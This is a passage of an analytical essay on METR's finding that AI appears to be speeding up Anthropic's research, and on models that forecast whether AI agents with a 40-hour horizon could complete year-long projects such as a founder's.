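The best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from a study of Anthropic that METR ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to quotations from the report on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

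METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, it attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers rather than working on its own. In informal polls, employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

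The study matters for other work only if the acceleration extends to that work. If the doubled pace applied to finding customers, the 68-month delay in the earlier example would shrink to 34 months. If it applied only to well-specified tasks, the delay would stay at 68 months while software pulled further ahead. METR doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

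Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no significant ones for the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the study and isn't confident about this.

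The acceleration may also have other causes. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR says that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

A more basic objection is that faster AI research doesn't make customers' feedback arrive sooner. Faster research would help only if it produced models that learn much more from each piece of feedback. Doubling the pace of progress on coding tests is little evidence that this will happen soon.

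Evidence on judgement is mixed. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research ideas, on tasks with verifiable answers. By contrast, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but those evaluations had no answer key.

### Why a year-long project is harder to forecast

A founder's work lasts for years, so even a 40-hour horizon may be little help in predicting whether AI can do it. By the delay formula, software horizons would grow from 40 hours to 2,000, about a working year, in 20 months at the current pace. Horizons for work that is 50 times behind software would take 41 months to reach 2,000 hours. These forecasts don't estimate how often an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at a 2,000-hour project today. That rate depends on how success declines as tasks get longer.

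Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and the chance of completing a task of length *T* with a horizon of *h* is

$$P = 2^{-T/h}$$

A 2,000-hour project contains 50 half-lives of 40 hours, so an agent's chance of finishing it is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

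Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues. Hamilton's model adds an exponent *k*:

$$P = 2^{-(T/h)^k}$$

A *k* of 1 gives the constant failure rate, and a lower *k* means the failure rate falls over time. Hamilton estimates *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows the chance of completing the 2,000-hour project with a 40-hour horizon.

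| How success declines | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| Hamilton's model for AI agents | 1 in 1,400 |
| METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6 | 1 in 30 |
| Hamilton's model for people | 1 in 19 |

METR's curve fits the existing data slightly better than Hamilton's model, but Ord thinks the difference is too small to show which to use. Yet their predictions for the year-long project differ almost fifty-fold. More tests on tasks lasting a few hours won't resolve this, because the predictions differ mainly for tasks far longer or shorter than the horizon.

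Real projects also give workers a chance to repair their mistakes. Suppose a project consists of 50 one-week parts, and an agent has a 50% chance of getting each part right on each attempt. If it notices 90% of its failures and tries again each time, it has a 91% chance of eventually getting each part right and a 0.9% chance of completing the whole project. If it notices 99% of its failures, its chance of completing the project rises to 61%. Retrying roughly doubles the agent's work, to about two attempts per part on average.

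This example assumes that every retry is a fresh chance and that any unnoticed failure ruins the project. Founders can often survive an unnoticed mistake for a while, but they can't always retry, for example after making a bad first impression on an important customer. Still, noticing mistakes could matter more for long projects than avoiding them. Founders get feedback much more slowly than programmers, so the two kinds of work could have very different success rates over a year even with the same 40-hour horizon.

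### Which observations would help

The most useful data would be time horizons for several kinds of work that people have to judge, measured on the same tasks for each new generation of models. At least one kind should be work that developers haven't trained their models on.

| Assumption | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Horizons for judged work double as fast as software horizons for several years | The ratio between the horizons keeps growing |
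| Slower improvement | The ratio keeps growing even where developers invest heavily | Judged work keeps pace with software or catches up |
| Progress follows investment | Performance jumps after developers start training on a domain and hardly moves before | Neglected domains improve as fast as those with heavy investment |
| Automated AI research solves the rest | Progress speeds up in neglected domains soon after AI research speeds up | Software speeds up while other work continues at its old pace |

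Some of these assumptions can be true together. If developers pay for training in every large domain at once, AI progress on other work may trail progress on software by a fixed delay until they stop paying. A sudden improvement in AI's sales skills could come from new training data or better research, and outsiders might not be able to tell which.

METR's evaluation-design task is a promising test for the effects of automated research. If METR's staff start to find AI-designed evaluations useful within one or two model generations, and developers haven't trained for that task, the acceleration at Anthropic probably extends beyond work with clear answers. For founders' work, comparable evidence would be agents getting better at choosing what to sell without training on real sales records.
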